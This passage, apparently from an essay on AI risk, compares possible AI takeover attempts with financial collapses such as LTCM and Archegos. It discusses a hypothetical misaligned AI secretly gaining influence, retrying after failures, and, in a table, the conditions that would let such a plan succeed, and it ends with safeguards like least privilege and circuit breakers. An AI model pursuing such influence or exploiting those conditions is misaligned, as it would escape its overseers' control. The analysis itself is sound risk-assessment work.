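People may also see a failure without understanding it. A trading loss appears as a number, often on the same day, but people can't tell its cause from the number alone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can fairly easily trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms it causes. If an AI tried to gain influence over a company and failed, the attempt might look like a software fault or an employee's mistake.

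People can also understand a problem and still not act on it. Traders kept using the standard CDO model after the crisis of May 2005, and Credit Suisse's managers didn't act on their own systems' warnings about Archegos.

How people respond to a failed attempt matters because the AI may try again. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, five independent attempts give it a 56% chance of at least one success. If people stop it after the first failure, its chance stays at 15%. So even if the AI's model is usually wrong, people have limited protection unless they notice the failures and act on them.

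A failed plan can also do great harm to others, as Archegos's did to its banks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a sufficiently powerful company with a poor attitude to safety might bring down civilization before going out of business. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They think the main problem there is the concentration of power, but the example also shows how an AI could cause a disaster without achieving any goal of its own.

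### When the analogy is strong and when it is weak

How much the financial cases imply about a particular AI depends on its circumstances:

| | The analogy is strong if | The analogy is weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Other people can withdraw them at short notice | The AI controls enough of its own to survive mistakes |
| Timing | The AI has to act by a deadline | It can wait |
| Form of the plan | Everything depends on one large action | It can take small steps and reverse them |
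| Testing | Trials would expose the plan | The AI can try out most of the plan during ordinary work |
| Margin for error | The plan needs many accurate predictions about people | It works however most people react |
| Opponents | They notice quickly and act together | They are slow or can't agree on what happened |
| Other AI systems | Many copies attempt the same thing and get in each other's way | The AI acts alone or the copies coordinate well |

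A misaligned AI that secretly prepared one large action while running on its developer's computers would resemble LTCM in most of these ways. AI systems that gradually gained money and influence by doing useful work would resemble it much less. Grace includes both gradual accumulation and rapid takeover in the standard case for AI risk. Gradual accumulation doesn't require a single unprecedented plan, so the argument from financial failures hardly applies to it.

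Some of the conditions are under people's control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend least privilege, the computer security principle of giving a system only the access it needs for its task. They also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when it passes a safety threshold. These measures would make it harder for an AI to build up reserves and easier for people to stop it after a mistake, even if nobody understood its plan.
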